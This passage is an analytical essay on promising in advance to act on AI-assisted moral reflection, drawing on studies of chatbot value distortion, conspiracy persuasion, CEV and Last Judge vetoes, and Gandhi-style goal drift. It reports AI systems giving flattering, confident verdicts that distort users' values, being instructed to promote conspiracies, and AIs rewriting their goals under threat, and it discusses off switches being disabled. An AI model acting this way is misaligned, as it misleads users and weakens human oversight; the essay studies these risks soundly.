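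Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations showed severe potential for distorted value judgements. A service with a hundred million conversations a day would have 10,000 to 100,000 such conversations daily. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In typical cases, users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The AI gave a confident verdict, such as that the partner was toxic, and users rarely pushed back.

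Users seem to like such conversations. Among those that users chose to rate, the ones with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from experiments with 3,996 Americans. The researchers told AI models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could shift belief substantially either way, and people rated the ones promoting conspiracies as more informative and collaborative. Later corrections reversed the effect, which is encouraging, but conspiracy theories can be checked against facts. It is less clear what would count as a correction if an AI had talked someone out of a moral conviction.

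Sharma and colleagues also looked for later regret, since people may approve of a conversation at the time and regret it afterwards. They found regret among people who had sent messages that the AI had written for them, often to a partner or relative. Some said "it wasn't me" or wished they had listened to their own intuition. Distorted actions of this kind appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted picture of reality and acted on it appeared in 0.048 per cent, but most of these users went on believing it and expressed no regret.

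The researchers detected no case in which a value judgement had actually been distorted. They warn against reading this as good news, because their method could find such a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. A user whose values had changed along with the judgement would have no regret to report. The definition also leaves open which values count for someone like Ruth, whose deeper principles may also change.

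### When the AI does not take a side

In the experiments so far, researchers told the AI what to favour. There is much less evidence about AI that helps people think without steering them towards a particular view, and most of it is not about lasting moral change.

The largest experiment, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), recruited 4,088 Americans. Most of them discussed policy proposals, on subjects such as taxes, climate and chatbot design, with one of six leading models. The models acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade. A control group talked with them about travel. After about ten minutes, 44 per cent of those who had discussed the proposals said that their views had changed. On a scale of 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points for political questions and 1.30 for questions about AI. These averages count movement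 in any direction, so they include some of the ordinary variation seen in the kidney choices.

Hewitt and colleagues then compared the changes with those in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups and questions experts. On the whole, the AI conversations moved opinion on each proposal in the same direction as the polls had, and the travel conversations did not. The polls give the researchers a standard that does not come from the AI or from the people it influenced. Ruth's brother has no such standard. The standard is imperfect because someone has to choose what goes into the briefings. Deliberation had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but talking with AI did not. The researchers suspect that the models told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this.

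Talking with AI can change people's priorities even when nobody has told the AI to favour a side, as happened in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026). A model helped participants reason about someone else's dilemma, and the participants then wrote that person a letter of advice or similar guidance in their own words. Their priorities shifted temporarily towards personally focused values. Much of what Lyu and colleagues found was not temporary, but the studies are hard to compare because they used different tasks and measures.

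Other projects aim to improve how people reflect. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports that people who discussed design decisions in groups that included AI agents got better at spotting ethical issues but improved less at reasoning about consequences. Participants gave much of the credit to exercises such as listing everyone a decision would affect, which people could also do without AI. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an assistant that asks questions about a personal decision and avoids giving advice. The experiment compared two versions of the assistant, one of which tracked the user's thinking to choose its questions, so it can't show how either version compares with thinking alone.

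*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype meant to help people understand their own values by arguing with a serious opponent. The user picks a concrete question about a subject such as abortion or war. One AI agent draws out their view and reasons, writes a summary and asks them to correct it. Before the argument begins, a second agent uses that summary to build an opposing set of values, so that the opponent will not drift into agreement. A third argues from those values while trying to locate the disagreement, for example by separating disputes about facts from disputes about what matters. The user then gets an analysis of the conversation, including how far they acknowledged uncertainty.

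Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, but nobody has yet tested whether it clarifies anyone's values. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that users might adopt the AI's summary of their beliefs in place of their own, treat the exchange as a debate to win, or become more entrenched in their views. They also warn that the opposing views might cover a narrower range than real opponents would offer.

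They also doubt that a rating scale can measure success. Someone whose answer to a question about immigration moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or have deferred to an AI that sounded authoritative. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), people talk with an AI confined to an earlier period of history and are instead asked whether the conversation made them reconsider their values. A yes would not show what prompted them to reconsider.

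## Do the conditions for self-binding hold for moral reflection with AI?

When Ulysses's crew tighten the ropes, or P's doctors detain him as he asked them to, they have good reasons to side with the earlier decision. The clearest cases of self-binding satisfy five conditions:

- The person knows from experience what the later state is like.
- A test that both the earlier and the later self could accept shows that the later judgement is impaired.
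- The episode ends, and the person can then review what happened.
- Whoever enforces the decision is not under the same influence.
- The binding is limited in scope and time.

P meets all the conditions if his doctors can show that he has lost capacity. Ulysses has never heard the Sirens, so he relies on Circe's warning instead of experience, but he mostly meets the others. A commitment that fails a condition may still be right, but it has lost one reason for letting an earlier decision override a later one, and its defenders need to give another.

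Whether the conditions hold for Ruth depends on what she promises. She could promise to act on whatever she concludes, not to let certain changes in her values affect what she does, or to finish the year before she acts or quits.

### What Ruth can know in January

P has been in hospital about twenty times, so he can list his warning signs and say what compulsory treatment is like. Ruth has no such knowledge of who she will be in December. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that transformative experiences limit how well people trying to do the most good can plan, individually and together. Ruth's year of moral reflection may well be such an experience, since it is partly meant to change what she cares about.

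This problem is most serious when someone promises to accept the outcome. Ruth would be agreeing to a conclusion she has not seen, and she cannot predict what will matter to the person who has to carry it out. Standing and Lawlor's safeguards allow psychiatric patients to commit only to treatments that have already worked for them, so a request for "whatever treatment turns out to be best" would fall well short.

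A promise to limit change requires less foresight. Ruth knows her children and what it would mean to lose them, but not why she might one day want to cut them off. Her rule covers the case she fears, in which the AI persuades her that family affection is a weakness, but it also covers reasons she has never considered. Schelling's ex-smoker had the same problem, because his forfeit made no exception for a harmless tobacco.

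Ruth is in a much better position to promise that she will finish. Most adults have lost interest in a new idea that once excited them, and most have wanted to quit something difficult that they were later glad to complete. She can also try the conversations for a month before committing to the other eleven.

The citizens who ask an AI what they would conclude about animals are ignorant in a different way. Their values will be the same when the answer arrives, but they have no idea what it will be.

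### Is Ruth's later judgement impaired?

A capacity test is useful in P's case because it measures abilities, not opinions. Even when manic, P could agree that someone who cannot retain or weigh information should not decide about treatment, while insisting that he can do both. Ruth would pass the same test in December and, if anything, do better than in January. She could explain what she believed in January, why she believed it, and what she has learned since.

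It is hard to think of another test that would favour Ruth's earlier self. Kanwal and Tran's distinction between four layers of preferences helps to explain why. The layers are short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. In the standard cases of self-binding, a short-term want conflicts with a higher-layer preference that has not changed. The clients of the Philippine banks, for example, wanted to spend money now but still wanted to have savings later. Moral reflection can change the top layer, and Ruth then has no higher layer by which to judge the change a lapse.

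The comparison with Ulysses also starts to reverse here, because he expects the song to make his judgement worse, while Ruth is talking to the AI in the hope of improving hers. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a paper on data privacy, distinguishes between temptation and uncertainty as reasons for discounting the future. According to the paper, people who know they face temptation do best to commit themselves in advance, but people who know they face uncertainty prefer to stay flexible, so their choice gives some indication of which is driving their behaviour. By that standard, someone who expects to learn a great deal about ethics should be reluctant to commit herself in advance.

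A simple calculation shows how much depends on which of these Ruth expects. Let q be the chance that a change of mind is an insight and not a mistake, g what she loses if she blocks an insight, and h what she loses if she acts on a mistake. Blocking the change is the better bet when

(1 − q) × h > q × g, or in other words q < h / (g + h).

If a mistake would be twice as bad for Ruth as a missed insight, she should block the change unless the chance of an insight is above two thirds. P has had so many episodes that he can put q close to zero for his own refusals, so his directive is a good bet almost however he weighs the two errors. Ruth has no such record, and she has to estimate g in January, when a real insight may look to her like a loss. A good process of reflection also raises q, so the more she trusts the AI to teach her something, the weaker her case for a veto over what she learns.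 If she has been wrong about ethics all her life, the veto would make it harder for her to correct that.

She might look instead for a test of how her views changed. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an example that makes this look difficult. A novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert them too may well call it brainwashing, but after reading it they would think it had helped them see the truth.

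One test that both selves might accept is whether the method of persuasion would have worked equally well for any conclusion. Teng and colleagues instructed a chatbot to push people towards strictness or leniency, and it could do either, which is a reason to distrust the moral views it produced. Carlsmith finds this test too narrow, since some harmful ideas might take hold precisely because of their content. The test may also be too broad. People become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and we do not usually think they should give up that attachment when they notice that they would have felt the same about another town.

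Partial tests are still useful. If the AI has told Ruth things that are false, or she agrees with the conclusion but is too weak-willed to act on it, both selves can recognise the fault. The promise to finish also lets her test some reasons by waiting. In March, when she wants to sell the house, Ruth can accept waiting until December because a sound reason for selling will still be sound then. She has less reason to accept waiting if she wants to quit in June because the conversations are harming her, and a good promise would take that difference into account.

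### Why later approval proves so little

The Sirens' song wears off, and P's episodes end. Ruth's year also ends, so she can check in December whether the agreed steps took place. Her new values should not affect the answer much. But the changes in her values are meant to last, so she may never judge the year by the standards she had before it.

Suppose she says in December that she is glad she did it. Almost any process that gives people new values, whether it is a cult or an excellent philosophy course, also tends to make them think well of it, because it brought them to what they now think is right.

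We can put rough numbers on how little her approval shows. Suppose half of all such years go well and half go badly, by a standard independent of what the participants think. If 95 per cent of people approve after a good year and 90 per cent approve after a bad one, Ruth's approval raises the chance that her year went well from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent. Her regret would be more informative, lowering the chance to about 33 per cent. If only 40 per cent of people approved after a bad year, her approval would raise the chance to about 70 per cent. So we need to know how often people approve of a process that has misled them.

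Nobody has measured this for a year of moral reflection, but there are reasons to think the figure is high. In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined, users who had taken on distorted beliefs during a conversation gave it a thumbs-up more often than average. People also tend to approve of their own choices when no AI is involved. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value their chosen option more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, as they are for anyone with a good reason to spend a year thinking about ethics.

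### Gladness that comes too late to be a reason

Even reasonable approval may be weak evidence that an earlier decision was right. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a choice between working on a paper and going to a film. She knows that if she works, she will be glad of it tomorrow, and this seems a good reason to work. But a fourteen-year-old thinking of having a baby could reason the same way, because she would love the child and never wish the child away. Harman thinks the girl should still wait until she is older.

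Harman thinks the young mother's gladness will be perfectly reasonable, though we might suspect that love will distort her judgement. She will have a particular child to love, and that gives her a reason to be glad even if she can see that her own life would have gone much better had she waited. Before she conceives there is no such child, so she does not yet have that reason.

Harman concludes that a tempting principle, which she calls Reflection for Desires, is false. According to the principle, if I reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and to be no worse informed and no worse a judge by then, I should have that preference now. She also rejects the weaker claim that it would be reasonable for me to have that preference now. Harman thinks it would not be reasonable for the fourteen-year-old to want to conceive now, whatever the girl will reasonably feel afterwards.

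Ruth might be in a similar position. By December she may have close friends in the animal rights movement and find it hard to imagine herself without them. Her gladness could then be reasonable without showing that she had a good reason in January to promise to act on whatever she concluded. According to Harman, an argument from future gladness is weaker if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. That inability is likely after a year that changes someone's deepest values, and a flattering AI could supply the misleading evidence.

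A defender of reflection can reply that Harman's fourteen-year-old is not supposed to learn anything about whether to have children at fourteen, whereas Ruth is supposed to become a better judge of moral questions. Harman allows that a similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth does not depend on whom we love. If moral views are such beliefs, and Ruth will be better placed to get them right in December, she has some reason to defer to her later self. But this argument depends on her judgement improving, and her gladness is no evidence that it has.

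### What could restore some weight to approval?

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks Harman still gives future gladness too much weight. Harman treats it as normally good evidence, though other facts can defeat it. Howard thinks it is no evidence at all until we compare it with how the person would feel on the other paths they could have taken.

Howard's best example is an anecdote about an old clown from the Fratellini family who said on television that his father, bless him, had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The son approves of what his father did, but if his legs had been left intact, he would presumably have been glad of that too. His actual approval is less trustworthy because the injury left him with far fewer options, and people in that position often come to prefer what they can still have. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.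 The father could have foreseen this problem even if he thought clowning was the best profession in the world.

Howard proposes that future attitudes can justify a decision if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Harman's evening with the paper passes this test, because she would have regretted choosing the film. Ruth's year probably does not, because if she never starts the conversations, she will most likely be just as content in December with her old values. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same problem in a standard that lawyers and policymakers might use, which asks whether a measure leaves people better off by their own lights. For life-changing choices, the standard may give no single answer, since people might be happy either way.

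Asking which choice would leave Ruth happier with her decision does not help either. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and can only just cope. A fifth would make life considerably worse for all of them, but she would be far more intensely glad to have the child than she would ever be to have prudently stopped at four.

Other people's experience could help Ruth decide. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman who cannot imagine being a mother can still decide rationally by relying on testimony. Harman also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad that their children exist. People who have finished a year with Ruth's AI would have a similar bias, and the AI may have biased them all in the same way. Ruth would learn more from those who finished the year and later abandoned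 its conclusions, since they have lived with both sets of values.

Researchers could also find out how often people approve of a bad process. They could give some participants a version of the year with planted errors and others a version without, then ask both groups whether it had been worthwhile. Participants' satisfaction would be some evidence of a good process if the misled group were much less satisfied, but almost none if both groups were equally satisfied. The experiment would need the participants' consent and a full explanation at the end, and factual errors would be easier to plant than moral ones.

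Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could also require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. Sharma and colleagues make a related comparison with people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. If Ruth still approved after a year away from the AI, we could rule out the warm feeling that follows a good conversation as the reason for her approval, but not a lasting mistake.

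The best evidence would be Ruth's approval of the year for reasons she already accepted in January. Jessica's endorsement of her detention carries weight because she asked for it beforehand. If Ruth writes in January that she wants to stop judging her sister more harshly than her friends, and in December she and her sister agree that Ruth has stopped, her satisfaction does not depend on anything the AI taught her to value. This kind of evidence is available only for the parts of the year that leave her old aims in place.

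### An AI that is both Siren and crew

Ulysses's crew are safe enforcers because they cannot hear the song. An AI that helps Ruth reflect is the source of the influence, but it may also be the most convenient enforcer, since it could run her calendar, hold back payments and remind her of what she promised. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI assistant, unlike a human, can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, as long as the person cannot switch it off. This lets them set aside most of the problems of willpower that occupied Strotz and Schelling, but it would also mean that the AI never releases Ruth from her commitment.

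Combining the two roles causes a different problem for each promise. If Ruth has promised to accept the outcome, the AI helps her reach a conclusion and then holds her to it. A flaw in its moral reasoning would affect both stages, and no one else could notice it. If she has promised to limit change, the AI has to resist a change that its own arguments may have caused. It also has to interpret the limit, for instance by deciding whether ringing her children once a year counts as cutting them off. If she has promised to finish, the AI may decide when she has finished, and a company that earns money from long conversations would have a motive to design it to keep raising new topics.

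Using a second AI as the enforcer would help only if it were independent. Kanwal and Tran distinguish what an AI does from how its designers set up the interaction, such as how it presents information and frames options. Two assistants from the same company could share the designers' influence even if one of them had never spoken to Ruth.

Her brother is more independent, though perhaps less so by December if Ruth has told him about every conversation. How much this matters depends on what he has to judge. He mostly needs to check the date to enforce a promise to finish the year. He has to recognise a forbidden act to enforce a limit on change, which is fairly easy if the limit is clear. He has to know what Ruth's conclusion requires to enforce it, and he may not understand the conclusion.

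The citizens are better off than Ruth here. They have not talked with the AI, so when its answer arrives, they can all still judge it without the AI's influence. They lose this advantage if the AI persuades them before they decide, or if it can put its answer into effect without asking them, as in Yudkowsky's proposal.

### How far and how long the promise binds

P's directive names particular treatments and applies for the weeks of an episode. Ruth's promise to accept the outcome could cover anything from her diet to her career, and it has no natural end. If she promised only to follow her conclusion about how much to give to charity next year, her promise would look much like an ordinary precommitment, and she would be risking a known amount of money.

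It is easier to decide which subjects a limit on change should cover than how long it should last. If the rule about her children lapses after a month and Ruth's values have changed permanently, she only has to wait. If it never lapses, the values she held one January will constrain her for the rest of her life. The young Russian's document had this second defect.

A promise to finish can be short and definite only if someone has decided what finishing means. "Twelve months" is clear, unlike "until I have thought it through properly", and Carlsmith explains why the second may never become clear. Suppose ten copies of a person could think about a question for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step. We could still ask why not use a hundred copies, or add a further set to check the checkers. Every stopping point seems open to the complaint that a longer process might have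 caught a mistake, so a promise to continue until no such complaint was possible would amount to a promise never to act.

### Could Ruth trust the process instead?

The promise to accept the outcome has done badly on these conditions so far, but its defenders may think the conditions are the wrong test. We often accept results that we didn't know in advance and don't like. A patient who trusts a blood test does not reject it because the news is bad. Perhaps Ruth can likewise decide in January that the process is good and then accept what it produces.

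We trust the blood test because doctors have checked it against whether people were ill, which does not depend on what the test shows. It is less clear what we could check moral reflection against. On a popular view that Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism, a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value, for example one with full information. On this view there is no separate fact for the process to get right, because its result makes the answer correct. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept the view but came to think that it could not provide a single authoritative standard.

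Carlsmith compares people with an imaginary machine whose goal is written down in a fixed place. Engineers could give the machine more knowledge and intelligence while keeping its goal the same. People's desires, habits and beliefs are more tangled. The process of reflection is supposed to turn them into a coherent set of values, so we cannot simply tell it to leave our values as they are. We need some other way to choose between processes, and Carlsmith finds problems with each of the obvious ones.

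It is unclear whether any one process of reflection is best regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but it does not determine how much weight Ruth should give a strong intuition against an elegant principle. She could also reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she learns things. Requiring the ideal Ruth to be calm, empathetic, or free of bias already involves value judgements about which feelings and influences should count.

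Ruth could instead choose the process she favours in January. But her views about processes may also conflict, and they are only some of her views. Suppose she approves of a process of reflection, and it leads to the conclusion that she has no special duties to her children. She could equally well accept that conclusion or decide that the process is flawed. Her approval of the process in January does not show which she should do, because it is not obvious why her opinion about processes should take priority over her love for her children.

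The remaining option is the process she would approve of after going through it but, as discussed above, such approval proves little. Carlsmith notes that someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make them regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

He still thinks reflection can be useful. Idealised versions of Ruth may disagree about a great deal, but if nearly all of them agree that some course of action would be a terrible mistake, she would be wise to listen. He suggests that she treat them as advisers she has to choose among, not as authorities who have already settled what she values. The further they develop beyond what she can understand, the less obvious it becomes that she should follow them. Even if an adviser is very helpful, it doesn't follow that she should promise in advance to do whatever they recommend.

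### When would the result have authority?

Moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, can reject the starting point of this argument. If there are such facts, good methods of reflection should converge on them, much as competent astronomers agree about the distance to the moon. Agreement among very different methods would then be evidence that they had found these facts, though agreement among ten runs of the same AI would be much weaker evidence. But realism alone does not imply that Ruth's AI can detect moral facts. Realism also makes an early veto more dangerous, because the veto could stop her from discovering them.

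Some people favour betting on convergence even if they are unsure about realism. They argue that if methods of reflection converge, a person who ignores them misses something important, and if they don't, no result is better than another, so following one loses nothing. One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that people with firm convictions do have something to lose, because they might give up what they care about most for a result that depended on which method they happened to pick. This seems right, and it suggests that Ruth should not treat all her views alike. As of January, she has never thought hard about eating meat, so she risks little by deferring to the result on that question, but she risks far more by deferring on whether to love her children.

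Others think it is enough for a person to endorse how their values change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes "preference-change preferences", which are preferences about how our preferences should form. Someone may welcome learning and deliberate work on their own character while rejecting subliminal influence and addiction. Ruth can decide on these preferences in January without knowing how her values will change, and in December she can check whether the AI followed them. This is a sensible way to rule out processes, but it is less able to show that an acceptable process has led to the right values. For example, the novel that turns altruists into egoists does so through ordinary reading, which most people would approve in advance.

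The most useful reply is that some changes come from facts and reasons that the earlier self would accept. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates changes of preference that come from learning or reasoning from what it calls genuine value change, which may come from drift, choice or transformation. After a genuine change, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. Suppose that in January Ruth sees no harm in eating fish because she believes they feel no pain. If the AI shows her good evidence that they do and she changes her mind, she can justify the change by her old standards. If she simply comes to care less about her family over the year, she has no such evidence to justify the change.

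This is the strongest justification for a promise to accept the outcome, but it also makes the promise less necessary. In January Ruth would already agree to change her diet if fish turned out to feel pain, so the promise adds only some protection against weakness of will. The promise would make the most difference if her earlier self would still object after hearing all the reasons, but this reply doesn't support it in that case.

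Conclusions that Ruth reaches by many small steps fall between the two. She might find each step reasonable when she takes it, yet she might have rejected the last one if she had seen it in January. A long mathematical proof can be like this, and so can recruitment into a cult, where each request is only slightly larger than the one before. Anyone who doubts the proof's conclusion can check every line by the rules they accepted at the start. Ruth's later steps have similar support only if she can justify them by standards she held in January, not just by those she picked up one step earlier.

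### A verdict on each condition

The table gives the results for Ruth, assuming that her values may change for good.

| Condition | Accept the outcome | Limit change | Finish the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the later state | No, she can foresee neither the conclusion nor her later concerns | Partly, she knows what she is protecting but not what might count against it | Mostly, she has felt boredom, distress and sudden enthusiasm before |
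| A shared test shows impairment | Only for weakness of will | Only if she can show falsehood or manipulation | Often for a passing enthusiasm, but not for a good reason to stop |
| The episode ends and she can review it | No, she reviews it with values the process may have changed | No, for the same reason | Partly, she can check the steps but not neutrally judge their effect |
| The enforcer is independent | Not if the AI enforces its own conclusion | Yes, if another person can apply a clear limit | Yes, if another person keeps track of agreed steps |
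| Scope and time are limited | Only if she restricts it to a small question | In scope, but a time limit may defeat its purpose | Yes, if she defines the end beforehand |

The main difference for the citizens is in the second row. They judge the AI's answer with the same abilities and values they had when they made their promise, so their objection doesn't indicate that their judgment is impaired. Anyone who wants to hold them to a promise to accept the outcome has to argue that the AI knows better, not that the citizens have temporarily become worse judges.

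Ruth can address some of these failures by choosing a different enforcer, narrowing the question or fixing an end date. But she cannot arrange to hold her old values again in December so that she can judge the new ones by them, and she cannot treat every change of mind as a symptom without giving up the reason she started talking to the AI.

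## What limits, vetoes and checks could be agreed before the reflection starts?

Before the reflection starts, Ruth and the citizens can still agree on rules that do not depend on where it leads. They might decide which conclusions to act on, how long to wait before acting on one, or who may stop the process. Yudkowsky suggested several such rules for CEV in 2004 and doubted some of them almost immediately.

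### Distant selves may say stop

Yudkowsky originally used distance, meaning how hard a wish would be to explain to the person today, to decide how much power the wish should have over the AI. Instructions to do something lose force quickly as distance grows, while warnings not to do something lose it much more slowly. If the AI found an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, Yudkowsky would not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he would probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

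Wishes also count for less if they are hard to predict or contradict each other. If the prediction becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

The rule binds the AI, and it protects people from instructions they cannot check. People can often still do later what the AI wrongly forbids, but if it wrongly carries out an order that nobody understands, they may be unable to undo the result. Ruth could apply the same rule. If the AI predicts that in ten years she will bitterly regret selling the house, she has a reason to hold off, but she need not join a monastery because it predicts that she will be glad she did, for reasons she cannot follow.

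People can phrase many demands as either warnings or orders. "Stop eating animals" sounds like a warning, but it would disrupt a country of cattle farmers as much as any order. A low bar for heeding warnings also gives selves we cannot understand a good deal of power over us, since they could forbid one harmless practice after another.

Yudkowsky's own objection was that he had confused a description of a pleasant world to live in with the starting point of the AI, whose job is to find out what people want, including what rules they want. A rule that programmers build in at the start can hinder its own removal. If every change requires compromise, for instance, people have to compromise even on how to remove that requirement. He decided that his rules about agreement and influence belonged in the starting point only if they did not make it hard to adopt better ones. Ruth would make the mistake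 he describes if she wrote in January that nobody may amend her rules except by the standards she holds in January.

### One person and one bit

Yudkowsky also asks whether the programmers should look at the predicted outcome before they let the AI act. Looking might catch a disaster, but it would also give people in the present a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad slavery had ended. Others might be horrified that federal law had settled the status of black people in every state instead of leaving it to each state's white voters. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if this was where it led. Yudkowsky thinks something about even a good future is certain to horrify us, because things will have improved.

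One option he considers is a Last Judge. The programmers would pick someone tolerant and broad-minded to look at the outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, adds that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off after a 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else. The judge can only approve or veto what the AI has worked out, because a judge who could send back comments could steer the AI towards their own tastes.

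The judge's veto works only if the programmers cannot keep submitting designs until one passes. Suppose that one design in ten is sound, and that the judge passes 90 per cent of sound designs and 20 per cent of faulty ones. With a single attempt, the programmers have a 9 per cent chance of running a sound system, an 18 per cent chance of running a faulty one, and a 73 per cent chance of running nothing. If they can keep submitting designs of the same quality, they will eventually run something, and the chance that it is faulty is 18/27, or two thirds. Arbital gives a similar warning about taking a dozen tries at defining CEV. The attempt that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

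Even a single judgement could be very hard. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a future society takes individual rights so seriously that it lets infants develop however their own minds lead them, even if they never become recognisably human. The judge sees weeping parents and reads wise philosophical justifications for the result. Yudkowsky did not expect this outcome, but he thought that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get at least one wrong. He left open whether a Last Judge was necessary. His general rule was to trust nothing, including moral principles, until you see that it works better than you do.

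Arbital also describes a judge who would be harder to shock, a wiser, extrapolated version of the people who contributed to the project. The AI would first work out what everyone would want on reflection, then ask this judge to approve or reject the result. If the judge rejected it, the AI would try again without the extrapolated selves who would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. It would shut down after a second rejection.

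Thomas Cederborg, in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, criticises relying on an extrapolated judge with an off switch. The switch might fail, or reckless people who are sure of their goal might remove it. Sensible people might also disable it if it kept stopping the AI while a rival team was about to launch something worse, because they could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the switch was faulty.

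Cederborg mainly argues that the judge might approve a terrible outcome even if the switch works. Suppose the designers want to extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is, so the process produces something that is not really Steve. This being fully understands the mistake, but because it knows it does not come from a human, it is uncomfortable vetoing a human project and lets the AI go ahead. Steve does not object because he never saw the flaw, and the AI is pursuing exactly the goal it has. Requiring the judge to approve of the process that made it would not help, because that favours judges who like whatever produced them. Ruth's approval in December has the same weakness.

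Cederborg does not estimate how likely any of this is, and does not oppose having a judge. The danger is false confidence in the judge, just as a driver who thinks a seat belt makes crashes harmless would be safer without one. The argument about the false Steve also does not apply to an ordinary human judge, who has the opposite fault of being too easily horrified.

### Small steps

One reader of Carlsmith's essay on idealised selves suggested that people could improve themselves in small steps, approving only the next step each time, so that they never had to judge a distant self. In January, Ruth might approve some conversations that correct her factual mistakes. In February, slightly better informed, she would decide what to try in March. The reader thought this would work well while the faults were obvious and urgent, but would lose much of its value after a few steps.

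Each self can change its values only as far as it can foresee the result. This protects Ruth from a sudden leap into values she finds alien, but not from many short steps in a bad direction. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the problem in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi refuses to take a pill that would make him a murderer, even for $1 million. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, since he will still be very peaceful and can give the money to charity, and then he gets the same offer again.

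The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, because 95 per cent is the lowest level of pacifism at which he can be sure of still pursuing his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares slightly less about peace and thinks 90 per cent would be fine. At 90 per cent he thinks the same about 85, and he eventually becomes violent.

We can make up a formula that behaves this way. Suppose taking n more pills is worth n − n²/10 million dollars to whichever Gandhi is deciding. The n is the money he gets, and n²/10 is how bad he thinks it would be to become that much more violent than he is now.

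| Pills he considers taking | Money | Harm, as he sees it now | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The original Gandhi would take five pills if he could choose the total. But if he decides about one pill at a time, and each new Gandhi measures the harm relative to his current state, he takes all hundred. Each pill looks like a gain of 0.9, for a total of 90, but the original Gandhi would value the result at −900.

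Gandhi could notice this in advance and refuse the first pill, but then he would miss $5 million that he could safely have had. Alexander suggests that he fix a stopping point instead. He might swear to take only five pills, or let a friend hold the things he treasures most, with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. At 95 per cent he will be tempted to move the line to 90, but he can gain at most 2.5 from the next few pills, so possessions worth more than that to him should be enough to stop him. Alexander calls the line a Schelling fence, after the same Schelling who wrote about self-command. Its exact position is somewhat arbitrary, but it works as long as people treat it as special.

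The fence is clearly a good idea here because we know that moving towards murder is wrong. But if each pill removed 1 per cent of a racist's prejudice, a fence at 95 per cent would preserve nearly all of the prejudice.

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, applied the Gandhi problem to CEV. He describes a man who wants to be more altruistic and keeps widening his concern until it covers practically everything. One commenter objected that altruism towards rocks was no improvement. Another was reminded of a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give black people rights because women might be next. Yudkowsky replied that if he showed the sequence to a young AI as an example of what not to do, it would ask him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. Another commenter imagined the human asking the AI to make him smarter first, and the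 AI then asking for a general rule for which ways of doing so were safe.

One suggestion was to have the AI simulate an argument between the first self and the last, and to accept the last self's values only if they convinced the first. Ruth as she was in January would then hear the case for her December values before anyone acted on them. But the AI would have to tell honest persuasion from manipulation, and it might already need to know a lot about ethics to decide which facts the first self should hear.

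### Should the first self approve every step?

A stricter rule gives the original self a say at every step. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) shows what can happen without such a rule. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips meets another whose only goal is to make thumbtacks. To make an alliance trustworthy, both change their goals to value the two products equally. Then a third, more powerful AI, whose goal is more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal.

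Suppose there would be 100 of each product without the alliance and 150 of each with it. The paperclip maker approves of the alliance under its original goal, because it would lead to more paperclips. Its new goal counts each product at half. A war would leave 50 of each, which is worth 50 under the new goal, while giving in would lead to 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips, which is worth 200. So the AI gives in and ends up with a goal opposed to paperclips, even though it approved each change under the goal it had at the time.

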